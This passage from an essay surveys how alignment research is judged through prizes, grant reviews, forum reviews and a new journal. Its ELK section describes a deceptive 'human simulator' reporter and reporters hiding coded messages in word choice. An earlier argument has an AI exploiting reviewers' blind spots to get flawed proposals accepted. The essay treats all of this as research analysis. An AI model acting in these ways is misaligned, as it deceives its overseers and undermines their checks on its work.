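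Soares had more success with a smaller claim. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a group will sometimes pass up a guaranteed gain. Soares reduced this to an example with two offers. The first would cost Alice $1 and give Bob $3, so Alice refuses. The second reverses the amounts, so Bob refuses. Accepting both would have left each of them $2 richer, and Soares pointed out that two capable people would see this and agree to both. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, after more abstract versions of the objection had failed to convince him.

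### Is judging easier than producing?

Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research while people check it. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, defended this plan by arguing that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. His examples included mathematical puzzles, sports, consumer products and academic papers, which take far longer to write than to review. He expected the same to be true of alignment research.

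Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people can check alignment proposals well enough. He argues that if they reward an AI for proposals that look good to them, a more capable AI will get better at exploiting the flaws in their judgment. If one wrong proposal in 1,000 has a mistake that reviewers can't see, someone who reads 50 proposals will probably never encounter such a mistake. But an AI that generates 10,000 wrong proposals will have about ten with mistakes reviewers can't see, and it can submit the ones they would like best.

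Wentworth has argued that checking a result isn't generally easier than producing it. For instance, anyone can write a program that runs forever, but no method can determine for every program whether it will run forever. *The Plan* predicts that even if AI does some of the research, progress will mostly depend on whether people understand enough to tell "slop from actual progress".

The cases above give some support to each side. Three people reviewed natural abstractions in much less time than the three or more years Wentworth had spent on it, which fits Leike's view. But Wentworth misjudged what his own theorem proved, and Turner took years to accept an objection that Ngo had already explained to him. Checking research can therefore be too unreliable to depend on, even when it is easier than producing the research.

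Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research distinguishes conceptual work from empirical and formal work. People can check empirical work with experiments and formal work with proofs, but they mostly have to judge conceptual work by thinking it through, and experts who do so often still disagree. Carlsmith suggests automating empirical research first and using it to find out when AI systems' conceptual work can be trusted, for instance by testing whether good habits learned on checkable problems carry over to conceptual work.

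The natural latents proposal has a formal part that a proof assistant could check, an empirical part about what networks learn, and a conceptual part about whether the theorem applies to human values. The formal part is the easiest to check, and checking it leaves the other two open.

The imbalance got worse in 2026 because AI can now produce correct mathematics faster than people can decide what it is good for. If a company released 722 theorems about agents, as OpenAI did with its mathematics papers, and measuring the relevance gap for each one took two hours, the eight people in active agent foundations organisations would each need about 180 hours. But AI systems could also help fill in the evidence column, since they are good at running many small experiments.

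They could work on a question from Adragna, a fellow at Dovetail, one of those organisations. A set of data may contain an enormous number of natural latents, and it isn't clear which ones an AI would learn. Ten dogs have "dog" in common, but each of the 1,013 possible groups of two or more of them may also share something of its own. Researchers could train many networks on the same pictures and see whether the networks settle on "dog", as people did.

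## Prizes and grant panels as judges

Few people will work out a relevance gap for free, so some funders pay for judgment. Contest judges compare finished entries and award prizes, while grant panels decide whether to fund work that hasn't been done yet. Both have deadlines, so a proposal at least gets an answer, but the judges still have to understand it.

### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new public work on AI alignment. Paul Christiano provided the money and made the final decisions. Entries could be any length and cover technical, philosophical or strategic topics, and the organisers warned that judging would be "subjective". When an entrant asked how self-contained an entry should be, one organiser answered that an entry with many links to its author's earlier writings might be hard to judge unless those writings were already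 well known. That's reasonable for judges with limited time, but most idiosyncratic theories depend on earlier writings that few people have read.

According to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, the four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and produced 17 awards. The awards total $60,000. The organisers published short explanations of why some of the entries won. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, for example, they praised Scott Garrabrant's list of ways that optimising for a proxy can go wrong, because it broke down a familiar problem in a new way.

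Kosoy won the third round with an essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, which later produced infra-Bayesianism. The organisers found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject, and liked that it explained why Kosoy was working on these problems. Kosoy later said that without the prize the essay would probably have come much later or not at all, because Kosoy doesn't like to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. Prompting a readable explanation may be the best thing a prize can do for a dense proposal, and it didn't require the judges to settle whether the agenda was right.

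The prize ended after the fourth round. In the discussion under Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), several people complained that it mostly rewarded work that would have happened anyway. One of them couldn't find any winner with a full-time project outside alignment. Turner, who won in the third and fourth rounds, objected that he had developed his first winning idea in his spare time, while researching molecule design. An organiser thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that the prize lacked prestige. One of the organisers promised to write up the lessons within a month, but a commenter who later looked for the write-up couldn't find it.

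Several winning ideas lasted. The learning-theoretic agenda was still active in 2025, and *Embedded Agency*, a fourth-round winner by Demski and Garrabrant, became a standard introduction to agent foundations. The prize may not have helped them, since both projects were already under way.

### A contest with a stated way to lose

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ran a contest with a different design in early 2022. The topic was *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting an AI to answer questions honestly when it knows the answers.

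In ARC's standard example, one AI, the *predictor*, watches video from a security camera pointed at a diamond and predicts what the camera will show next. A second AI, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions. People want an honest reporter, which tells them what the predictor knows. But training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which says what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers until someone makes the camera show something false.

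In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered up to $50,000 for a way to train an honest reporter. ARC had already published a list of counterexamples, which are situations where earlier strategies would fail. A strategy that survived the whole list won at least $5,000, even if ARC then thought of a new counterexample that broke it.

One strategy, proposed by Sam Marks, was to penalise reporters whose answers change suddenly when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a thief tries to hide a robbery by putting up a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond in its place. Putting up the screen takes 1 second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. The tenth attempt takes 1/512 of a second, fast enough to fall between two frames of the video. An honest reporter reports that the diamond is gone after both the ninth and tenth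 attempts. A human simulator reports that it is gone after the ninth, because a person would see the screen go up, but still there after the tenth.

Someone then has to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. For illustration, the penalty could be 1 for a flipped answer, divided by the change in the state. If the predictor stores the screen's timing as a number, the ninth and tenth attempts differ by 1/512. The human simulator's answer flips between them, so its penalty is 512. The honest reporter's answer stays the same, so its penalty is 0.

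ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Suppose the film is playing in front of the camera in two worlds, and the predictor's descriptions differ by one word, with "the diamond is on the pedestal" in one and "the diamond is not on the pedestal" in the other. An honest reporter has to change its answer, but a human simulator answers "still there" both times because the film is the same.

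| Reporter | Penalty when the state is a number | Penalty when the state is sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 1 |
| Human simulator | 512 | 0 |

In the second case, training with this penalty would favour the human simulator. ARC considered asking the predictor for a smoother description, but the world isn't always smooth. A tiny difference in a ball's momentum can completely change where it is a few seconds later. ARC couldn't find a version of the idea that reliably favoured honesty. Marks still won $20,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

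ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC sorted about 90 percent of the proposals into families and published counterexamples to those families, so most entrants who lost could find out why.

A contest like ELK is easier to judge than an open call. The judges of the AI Alignment Prize had to compare a list of proxy failures with research agendas and ideas for AI design, without a common scale. An ELK judge only had to describe one situation in which a strategy fails, which others could then check. Entrants could also test their ideas against ELK's list of such situations before submitting them. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* recommended the contest partly because it asked for one move in a game, with examples, instead of progress on a vague goal.

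The judges still needed discretion. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers helped another AI, and ARC objected that a reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could always do this, so proposals that failed this way got only an honourable mention. If a proposal blocked such simple codes, ARC's counterexample had to be a reporter that hid its message in invented facts, for instance about the dark side of the moon. This required an extra pessimistic assumption, so those proposals won prizes, worth at least $4,000 more than an honourable mention. Which award a proposal got therefore depended on how pessimistic ARC thought it was fair to be. ARC admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards, and said it had no time to correct mistakes.

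The rules also didn't remove the problem of unfamiliar language. ARC offered quick replies to rough outlines, and one of its stock answers was that it couldn't easily understand the proposal. ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered one entrant's outlines, and the entrant posted the outlines under *Prizes for ELK proposals* and asked for an explanation. That's a good use of a public list of counterexamples, but such a list only works when the organiser has defined the problem in advance, so nobody could have written one for infra-Bayesian physicalism.

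In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report that set out the problem, ARC was optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022. The contest didn't produce a solution, and ARC had already considered most of the submitted approaches. ARC has since turned to heuristic explanations of neural networks.

### Two essay contests

The AI Alignment Awards of 2022 and 2023 set two essay questions. About ten students graded the entries without knowing who had written them, and those that scored 85 or more went to about five senior researchers. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports 118 submissions, seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions.

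Blind grading helps unknown authors because judges can't rely on track record. But students may be less able than experts to tell a new idea from a confused one, so an idiosyncratic essay could easily fail before a senior researcher saw it. A commenter warned that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the judging was fair.

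The organisers published comments from the judges. One judge wrote that an entry's idea was interesting and new to them, but that the paper did little to develop it technically. This comment prompted a reader to point to two papers by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on a similar idea.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran a contest in 2023 for essays that could change its views on AI risk. An essay could do this by shifting a judge's estimate of when advanced AI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was, or by clarifying a concept or an important disagreement. Open Philanthropy (2023) lists two first prizes of $50,000. One went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for the sharp left turn. The other went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an argument about interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone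 rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates. Rates weren't high enough, so the essay concludes that markets don't expect either outcome that soon.

The results annoyed some readers. One, who had already published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, couldn't see why the judges rated the essay so highly. He or she also complained that nobody could tell which of the winning arguments the judges had accepted, so the entrants' and judges' work might go to waste. Others took the list as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI, and one was "really quite upset". A staff member replied that the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges, who had wanted the best challenges to their own views, and that the winning essays hadn't changed those views much.

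The complaint about missing reasons was fair, because readers will treat a $50,000 prize as an endorsement unless the judges say which parts they believe. The judges could have prevented much of the confusion by writing even one paragraph per essay, naming the most useful argument and their main doubt.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy made its most thorough attempt to judge dense proposals in 2016, when it considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results in agent foundations and reviewed five of them. The reviewers included four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered, and the staff and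 advisers met for a day to discuss it.

Four of the five results concerned *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that you could work out with enough computing time. For example, if you don't know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, it seems sensible to assign a probability of one in ten to its being 7. But ordinary probability theory assigns either 0 or 1, because the definition of π determines the digit. The remaining paper showed how the HOL proof assistant could reason about its own proofs.

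Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, predicted the outside reviews. The table shows the probability he assigned to a "good" verdict for each of the four papers. Outsiders didn't review the fifth result, which was still confidential.

| Paper | Soares's chance of "good" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | Impressive work that few people could do |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Sound but not very interesting |
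| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | Gaps in the proofs, and little new |
| Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares was right that the reception would be cool overall, but wrong about the details. He gave the HOL paper only a 10 percent chance, and it did best. He also said he'd be quite surprised if anyone found the third paper incorrect.

The two outside reviewers of that third paper disagreed about how hard its results were to prove. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the first reviewer found several gaps in the proofs. The main argument needed certain quantities to depend only on past observations, but their definitions seemed to let in information from the future. This reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to reproduce the results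 and a month or two to write them up correctly. The second thought any competent graduate student could derive them "in a day or two". The second reviewer also wanted more rigorous proofs but didn't identify the same gaps, and an estimate of a proof's difficulty doesn't mean much from someone who hasn't checked it closely.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It likened the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

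Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but still gave it $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy thought its assessment might be wrong, since few people were clearly qualified to make one, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser. It also wanted to support a wider range of approaches, credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the alignment problem, and thought MIRI should get something for the time its staff had spent on the review.

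### MIRI's response

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications arguing that the quantities did depend only on past observations. He also agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone. The first gives a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the second gives a way to learn patterns such as how often a digit comes up. MIRI found it interesting that the simple methods for doing each didn't fit together.

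On relevance, Soares thought the two sides disagreed about how hard it is to align an AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He found it very difficult to pass on the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before the reviews that really useful ideas would probably have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He saw a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused.

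Yudkowsky may be right about useful ideas, but if he is, outsiders will find the research very hard to judge. Reviews do little to distinguish good work from bad if both leave reviewers unimpressed. Suppose a funder initially gives the research a 50 percent chance of being good, and reviewers are unimpressed by bad work 95 percent of the time. If they're also unimpressed by good work 80 percent of the time, an unimpressed response lowers the chance only to 46 percent. If they're unimpressed by good work 30 percent of the time, it lowers the chance to 24 percent. MIRI expected something like the first case and Open Philanthropy seems to have assumed something closer to the second, but neither had a track record that could show which was right.

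Some of the trouble was avoidable. Soares later admitted that Dewey's written summary, halfway through the process, had revealed many misunderstandings, and that he should have asked Dewey to explain MIRI's ideas back to him much more often. He also thought the chosen papers were poorly suited to outside review, and would have picked others to show technical skill. A critic replied that MIRI could hardly hope for a fairer hearing, and that weak research explained the verdict better than poor communication did. The critic has a point about fairness, since Dewey and Christiano, who were both involved, had worked with MIRI before. But 100 hours of study hadn't removed the misunderstandings.

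### Logical induction and the larger grant

The fifth result was *logical induction*, which combined what the two weaker papers had done separately. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical claims, where a contract pays $1 if its claim turns out to be true. A contract's price is the reasoner's probability that the claim is true.

Suppose a market keeps charging 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the next digit of π is 7. A trader who sells one for every digit has to pay out on about one in ten, so they make about 10 cents per contract on average. That comes to about $100 after 1,000 digits, and the profit keeps growing. A *logical inductor* sets its prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its price for a 7 therefore has to settle near 10 cents, unless there's a fast way to predict the digits.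 The same rule makes its prices logically consistent. If two claims can't both be true but their prices add up to $1.20, a trader can sell both and keep at least 20 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can do this, but the program is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had made a similar criticism of *Inductive Coherence*, because a real system has to act after a limited time.

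In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* gives two main reasons. Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the field by then, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and had impressed at least one of its close advisers. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work.

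Open Philanthropy gave a lot of weight to one enthusiastic review of MIRI's work on logical induction. If 13 people read a bad theory and each has an independent 10 percent chance of loving it, there's a 75 percent chance that at least one will. But logical induction was a stronger result than the papers the outside reviewers had seen, and Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't normally make such a grant for this reason alone. Its advisers mostly remained sceptical. The review only made it more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, which can be enough for a funder that makes many bets.

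The review was better evidence of the mathematics' quality than of its value for alignment. That same year, Dewey wrote that this kind of research had only about a 10 percent chance of being very helpful. He had found no case where a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. MIRI's agent foundations team closed without producing the kind of application he was looking for.

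### The UK Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with partners that include governments, charities and AI companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects. The total funding available has grown to £27 million.

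AISI assessed every application on five criteria. It hasn't said how it weighs them, but an unfamiliar theory would probably do well on only one:

| Criterion | How an unfamiliar theory might score |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Poorly, unless the applicant can explain the relevance gap briefly |
| Feasibility | Uncertain, because nobody knows in advance whether the theorems are provable |
| Innovation | Well, if the assessor can tell new ideas from new names for old ones |
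| Actionability | Poorly, if the first practical use is years away |
| Team capability | Well for a known professor, poorly for someone working alone |

Applicants can improve some of these scores. Someone proposing more work on infra-Bayesianism could promise an algorithm for one class of problems, like the one Kosoy and Pathak later produced, and describe it in the language of robust learning. An assessor could judge whether that was feasible without accepting the whole theory. QACI would be harder to present this way, because nobody knows how to build an AI that faithfully pursues a formula.

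Only about one in eight applications reached the second stage, but 59 percent of those won grants. An unfamiliar theory is therefore most likely to fail at the first stage, when assessors know least about it. AISI helped applicants improve their plans and budgets only after shortlisting them.

The awards do include theoretical work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. In one of AISI's three highlighted projects, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. Another, led by two Stanford researchers, studies a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. These examples show that AISI will fund unusual theory from eminent people, but not that it would fund such work from an unknown author. AISI planned to open its next round in summer 2026.

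An author can also look for a funder who already understands the theory. Kosoy organised a prize for contributions to the learning-theoretic agenda, offered by ALTER, a research organisation in Israel. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* explains that the main aim was to find people to hire. Kosoy could recognise a good contribution that another panel would have struggled to read, but had an obvious interest in the agenda's success. ALTER planned to announce only the winner and keep the scores private, so outsiders would learn little about how good the other entries were.

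## Forum reviews and the Alignment Journal

Prize judges and grantmakers give authors a decision, but rarely a detailed account of what is right and wrong with the work. Peer review at academic journals provides more detail, because researchers in the same field read a paper closely and send written criticisms before publication. Alignment researchers have tried to build something similar, first in an unofficial project on the Alignment Forum, then in LessWrong's yearly review, and now in a journal that pays its reviewers.

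### An unofficial trial on the Alignment Forum

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret started *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, a series of in-depth reviews, to learn what peer review for alignment would look like. They asked readers to suggest posts to review, and hoped eventually to write guidelines for an official process. One researcher replied that authors should be able to request an attack on an idea once they felt confident in it. Someone else worried that unsolicited public reviews would discourage people from posting unfinished ideas. Letting authors choose when they want a review would address both comments.

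The second review covers *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda in which Abram Demski suggests that an AI should learn to follow norms roughly as people learn a language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, and the rules people do state don't quite match how they talk, but children still learn it. An AI would similarly have to learn from human feedback without fully trusting any of it.

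If an editor tells a writing assistant never to start a sentence with "but", then keeps approving sentences that do, the assistant has to decide whether to trust the rule or the approvals. The editor could tell it which counts for more, but that feedback may also be mistaken. Each level of feedback needs another level to correct it, so Demski looks for ways to learn all the levels at once.

Jérémy Perret, who wrote the review with the approval of the other two, makes three main criticisms:

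- Language is an awkward example, because it has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, so an AI could write better than people in many genres without getting closer to one ideal.
- The last part, on a possible method called "recursive quantilizers", is much more technical than the rest and belongs in a separate post.
- Demski argues that an AI with these abilities would be useful, but not that safety depends on them. Demski had made that argument in a later post.

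Perret also considers three ways to stop the endless levels and finds none of them satisfying. For example, one rule, such as a preference for simple explanations, could govern every level, but then nothing would correct a misuse of it. Perret doesn't hold this against Demski, because a research agenda only has to set out the open problems.

These comments are useful, and Perret's summary could help a newcomer decide whether to read the post. But the most technical part was checked the least. Perret reports Demski's conclusion that the quantilizer method falls short of the requirements but doesn't say whether the argument for that conclusion is correct.

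### A misreading that three reviewers missed

The project first reviewed a post about how soon transformative AI might arrive. Its author asks what developers could build with a trillion times more computing power than they had in 2020, and thinks this would very likely be enough for transformative AI. The author adds that people who agree should expect such AI sooner. Shimi and colleagues wrote that the argument depended mostly on developers being able to get that much computing power soon. In the comments on *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, the post's author replied that the argument doesn't depend on this, and that developers won't be able to get that much soon.

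This example uses invented numbers to show how the argument works. You start with the beliefs in the second column, then read the post and become convinced that a trillion times more computing power has an 80 percent chance of being enough.

| Extra computing power needed | Your belief before | After, in the author's view | After, in a reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a million times | 25% | 40% | 25% |
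| Between a million and a trillion times | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| More than a trillion times | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The author would scale up the first two rows equally. The chance that a million times is enough then rises from 25 to 40 percent, which matters even if nobody gets a trillion times more for decades.

One reviewer admitted misreading a key sentence but then raised a better objection. Learning how to build something for a trillion dollars gives you no reason to think you could build it for a million, so the reviewer argued that all the extra probability should go to the middle row.

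Another commenter used two coins to show that this can happen. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If you see that the second coin landed heads, you can rule out a score of 3. But you've learned nothing about the first coin, so the chance of a 1 stays at 50 percent and the chance of a 2 rises to 50 percent.

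The discussion was productive, but three people had worked on the review without catching the mistake, and the correction in the comments didn't reach everyone. When LessWrong later reviewed its posts from 2021, *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* recommended Shimi and colleagues' review. The post's author commented there that a different reviewer, Zach Stein-Perlman, had understood the post quite well. The organiser agreed that Shimi and colleagues hadn't described the argument fairly, and regretted not having read more of the discussion under their review. The post's author still supported rewarding them. Sending the author a draft would probably have prevented this, and Chan and colleagues later did that with their review of natural abstractions.

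Shimi, Collman and Perret don't seem to have explained why they stopped. The most likely reason is the effort involved. The organiser of the 2021 prizes thought that serious reviews take a lot of work and bring little reward, and these reviews had no official status that might have made up for the lack of reward.

### LessWrong's yearly review

Each year, LessWrong users evaluate older posts by holding a preliminary vote, writing reviews of the posts that interest them, and voting again. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. The EA Forum copied this rule for its own review, and *Decade Review update posts need 1 review to advance* explains that posts might otherwise do well just because of their original karma. With less than a week left in the reviewing period, only 61 EA Forum posts had a review.

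The rule disadvantages dense posts, because people are unlikely to review something they can't follow. It also doesn't ensure that reviewers understand what they review. A review like the one that praised infra-Bayesianism "without actually understanding it" would satisfy the rule.

In early 2023, a LessWrong administrator posted *Review AI Alignment posts*, which asked alignment researchers to use the site's yearly review as a trial of peer review. Many people had told the administrator that the field needed more review, but an official process seemed premature because the field had so few shared standards. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. The leading ones included *Finite Factored Sets*, a long piece of new mathematics, and ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge.

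Rohin Shah, who had written the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that this would work. Shah thought a lot of alignment work was confused or stated its points without arguing for them, but that reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors. Shah expected reviewers to skip the details and repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether the work was worth doing. Repeating those disagreements doesn't help readers who already know them. A reviewer who has checked the details can show which parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Shah.

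One commenter answered that reviewers can help even if they make more mistakes than authors, as long as they make different ones. If an author catches 90 of the 100 mistakes in a draft, a reviewer who catches only half of all mistakes will still find about five of the remaining ten, provided the two tend to overlook different things. Shah accepted this point but still didn't expect reviewers to find the problems.

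Another commenter proposed splitting each review into a part on the work's importance and a part on its details. Shah said that it would depend on who the reviewers were, how much time they spent and what they got in return. These seem like the right questions, since requiring a section on details doesn't ensure that a reviewer will spend a week on a proof.

A member of LessWrong's team thought that critics like Shah and Shlegeris could write good reviews themselves, and that each review would be useful even if few others took part. Shah replied that they did give feedback, but mostly in private and on papers. Shah said that publishing it might take ten times as much work, because Shah would have to explain everything to readers with very different backgrounds and would want to meet a higher standard.

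Perret's review fits Shah's prediction because it is strongest on the general ideas and weakest on the technical argument. But Chan, Lang and Jenner's review of natural abstractions, from the same year, shows that outside reviewers can work through the details. Doing so takes far more time than most people will spend on posts for a yearly vote.

The yearly review also comes late. The LessWrong team member suggested that detailed reviews are most useful soon after publication, and big-picture reviews a couple of years later. That seems right for dense proposals, because people need to know about a gap in a proof before they build on the theorem, but it may take years to see whether the theorem is useful.

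*It's possible the Alignment Review might include things not published on the Alignment Forum* raises the concern that a ranked list in such a review would sort work by prestige, and suggests putting the posts in random order.

During the 2023 discussion, one researcher described a possible alternative, a well-funded journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week, and return first reviews within two weeks. Another person objected that a separate journal would divide people's attention, and preferred to pay for reviews on LessWrong. A third had heard several such ideas before, from people who had been too busy to carry them out.

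### Who runs the Alignment Journal and what it accepts

A team started such a journal, the Alignment Journal, in 2026. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run it day to day, but eight senior editors have authority over scholarly decisions. They include Kosoy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who studies how neural networks learn. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead the review of each paper, and the full board hears appeals. Seven people, including Paul Christiano and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, advise on strategy. A charitable fund for AI safety is paying for the first year.

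The organisers said in March that they would take their first submissions in April at the earliest. Later that year they began inviting papers from selected authors, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The rules have therefore not been tested much.

The journal judges papers mainly on three criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs and arguments must be sound, and authors must state caveats as prominently as their seriousness requires, in the abstract if necessary.
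- **Insight.** A paper must improve people's understanding of intelligent systems. It doesn't have to be new in the strict sense, so a good synthesis or translation of existing work can qualify.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the best thing they could read now.

These criteria suit dense work better than those of a typical machine-learning conference. The value criterion doesn't require wide appeal, so a paper could qualify even if only a few specialists needed it. The rule on caveats would also have helped readers of QACI, because Leake and Persson would have had to say at the start which parts of the construction they only hoped would work.

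The journal also wants more negative results, including counterexamples, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. If Sandberg's team concluded that Landry's argument couldn't be formalised, a paper explaining why would be in scope. The insight criterion allows translations like Gelb's course on infra-Bayesianism, although the course would need to be turned into a paper and meet the other criteria.

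Editors reject some work without sending it to reviewers, including benchmark papers, training methods that authors judge mostly by performance, surveys without much synthesis, and "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution". Philosophical proposals risk being put in the last category. An editor would have to decide quickly whether *Learning Normativity*, for example, makes a strong conceptual contribution or just lists problems. The journal says it welcomes a conceptual argument if it is "precise enough to be wrong". That standard is fair, but readers may not be able to apply it to an idiosyncratic essay until they have worked out what its terms mean.

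When someone asked about very speculative philosophy, one of the organisers replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal. That concern is understandable, but it means the least formal proposals will still depend on the forums for review.

Authors must also post their papers under their own names in one of five standard preprint repositories, such as arXiv or PhilPapers, unless the repository doesn't allow that type of paper. A forum sequence like the original infra-Bayesianism posts would therefore have to be rewritten as a paper first. The rewriting takes time, but a single paper with a fixed text is easier to review than a set of linked posts.

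### How the review works

While the Alignment Journal reviews a paper, the reviewers stay anonymous and the discussion is private, so that junior researchers can criticise senior ones without fear of retaliation. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. During review, the manuscript also appears on the journal's homepage, and anyone can volunteer to review it. This could help dense proposals get reviewed by the few people who already want to study them.

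The Alignment Journal's draft plan also lets reviewers ask the author questions before writing a full report, a step that would have helped Shimi and colleagues. The organisers hope reviewers will rarely need to, since such questions suggest the paper is badly explained, but they don't want anyone to write a long report based on a misconception.

Each accepted paper comes with a *reviewer abstract*, a short public summary and assessment by one of its reviewers. The reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who should read it. The organisers tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They told reviewers to describe specific faults without giving an overall verdict, and suggested 150 to 500 words.

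One of the ODYSSEY papers, Demski's *Communication & Trust*, is about *updateless decision theory*, a close relative of functional decision theory. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. Demski asks whether such an agent would ever want to rewrite itself to decide differently.

The answer depends on which problems count as fair. If someone fines every updateless agent regardless of what it chooses, the agent has a good reason to rewrite itself, but that reason has nothing to do with the quality of its choices. Demski therefore defines fairness formally, which the original paper on functional decision theory failed to do. He proves that in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which this trust is justified.

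In his reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann explains both results and suggests that the definition of fairness may be the more important contribution. He also warns that the formalism is dense, that readers who want surprising mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the theorems need strong assumptions. The last warning is especially useful because Demski, in his own abstract, criticises earlier proofs for relying on such assumptions.

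Herrmann also points out that the framework can't settle the dispute between updateless theories and theories in which agents respond only to what they have actually seen. Suppose one copy of an agent sees a red light and another copy sees a green one. Demski's formalism treats this in the same way as a single agent that sees one of the two colours. That suits an updateless theory, which makes one plan for both colours, but not the other kind of theory. Demski acknowledges this limit, but a reader might take days to find it in the paper.

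These few paragraphs would be very useful to someone deciding whether to read a dense paper, but Herrmann doesn't mention whether anyone checked the proofs line by line. With one more sentence about this, readers would know how much checking they still had to do themselves.

### What reviewers would earn

The journal expects to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 each. Its draft formula starts with $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices. An excellent review doubles that amount. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week the review is submitted ahead of the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

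| Review | Base pay | For excellence | For speed | For the abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, standard, within three weeks | $500 | – | $100 | – | $600 |
| 20 pages, excellent, within two weeks | $500 | $500 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |
| 68 pages, standard, at the deadline | $1,460 | – | – | – | $1,460 |

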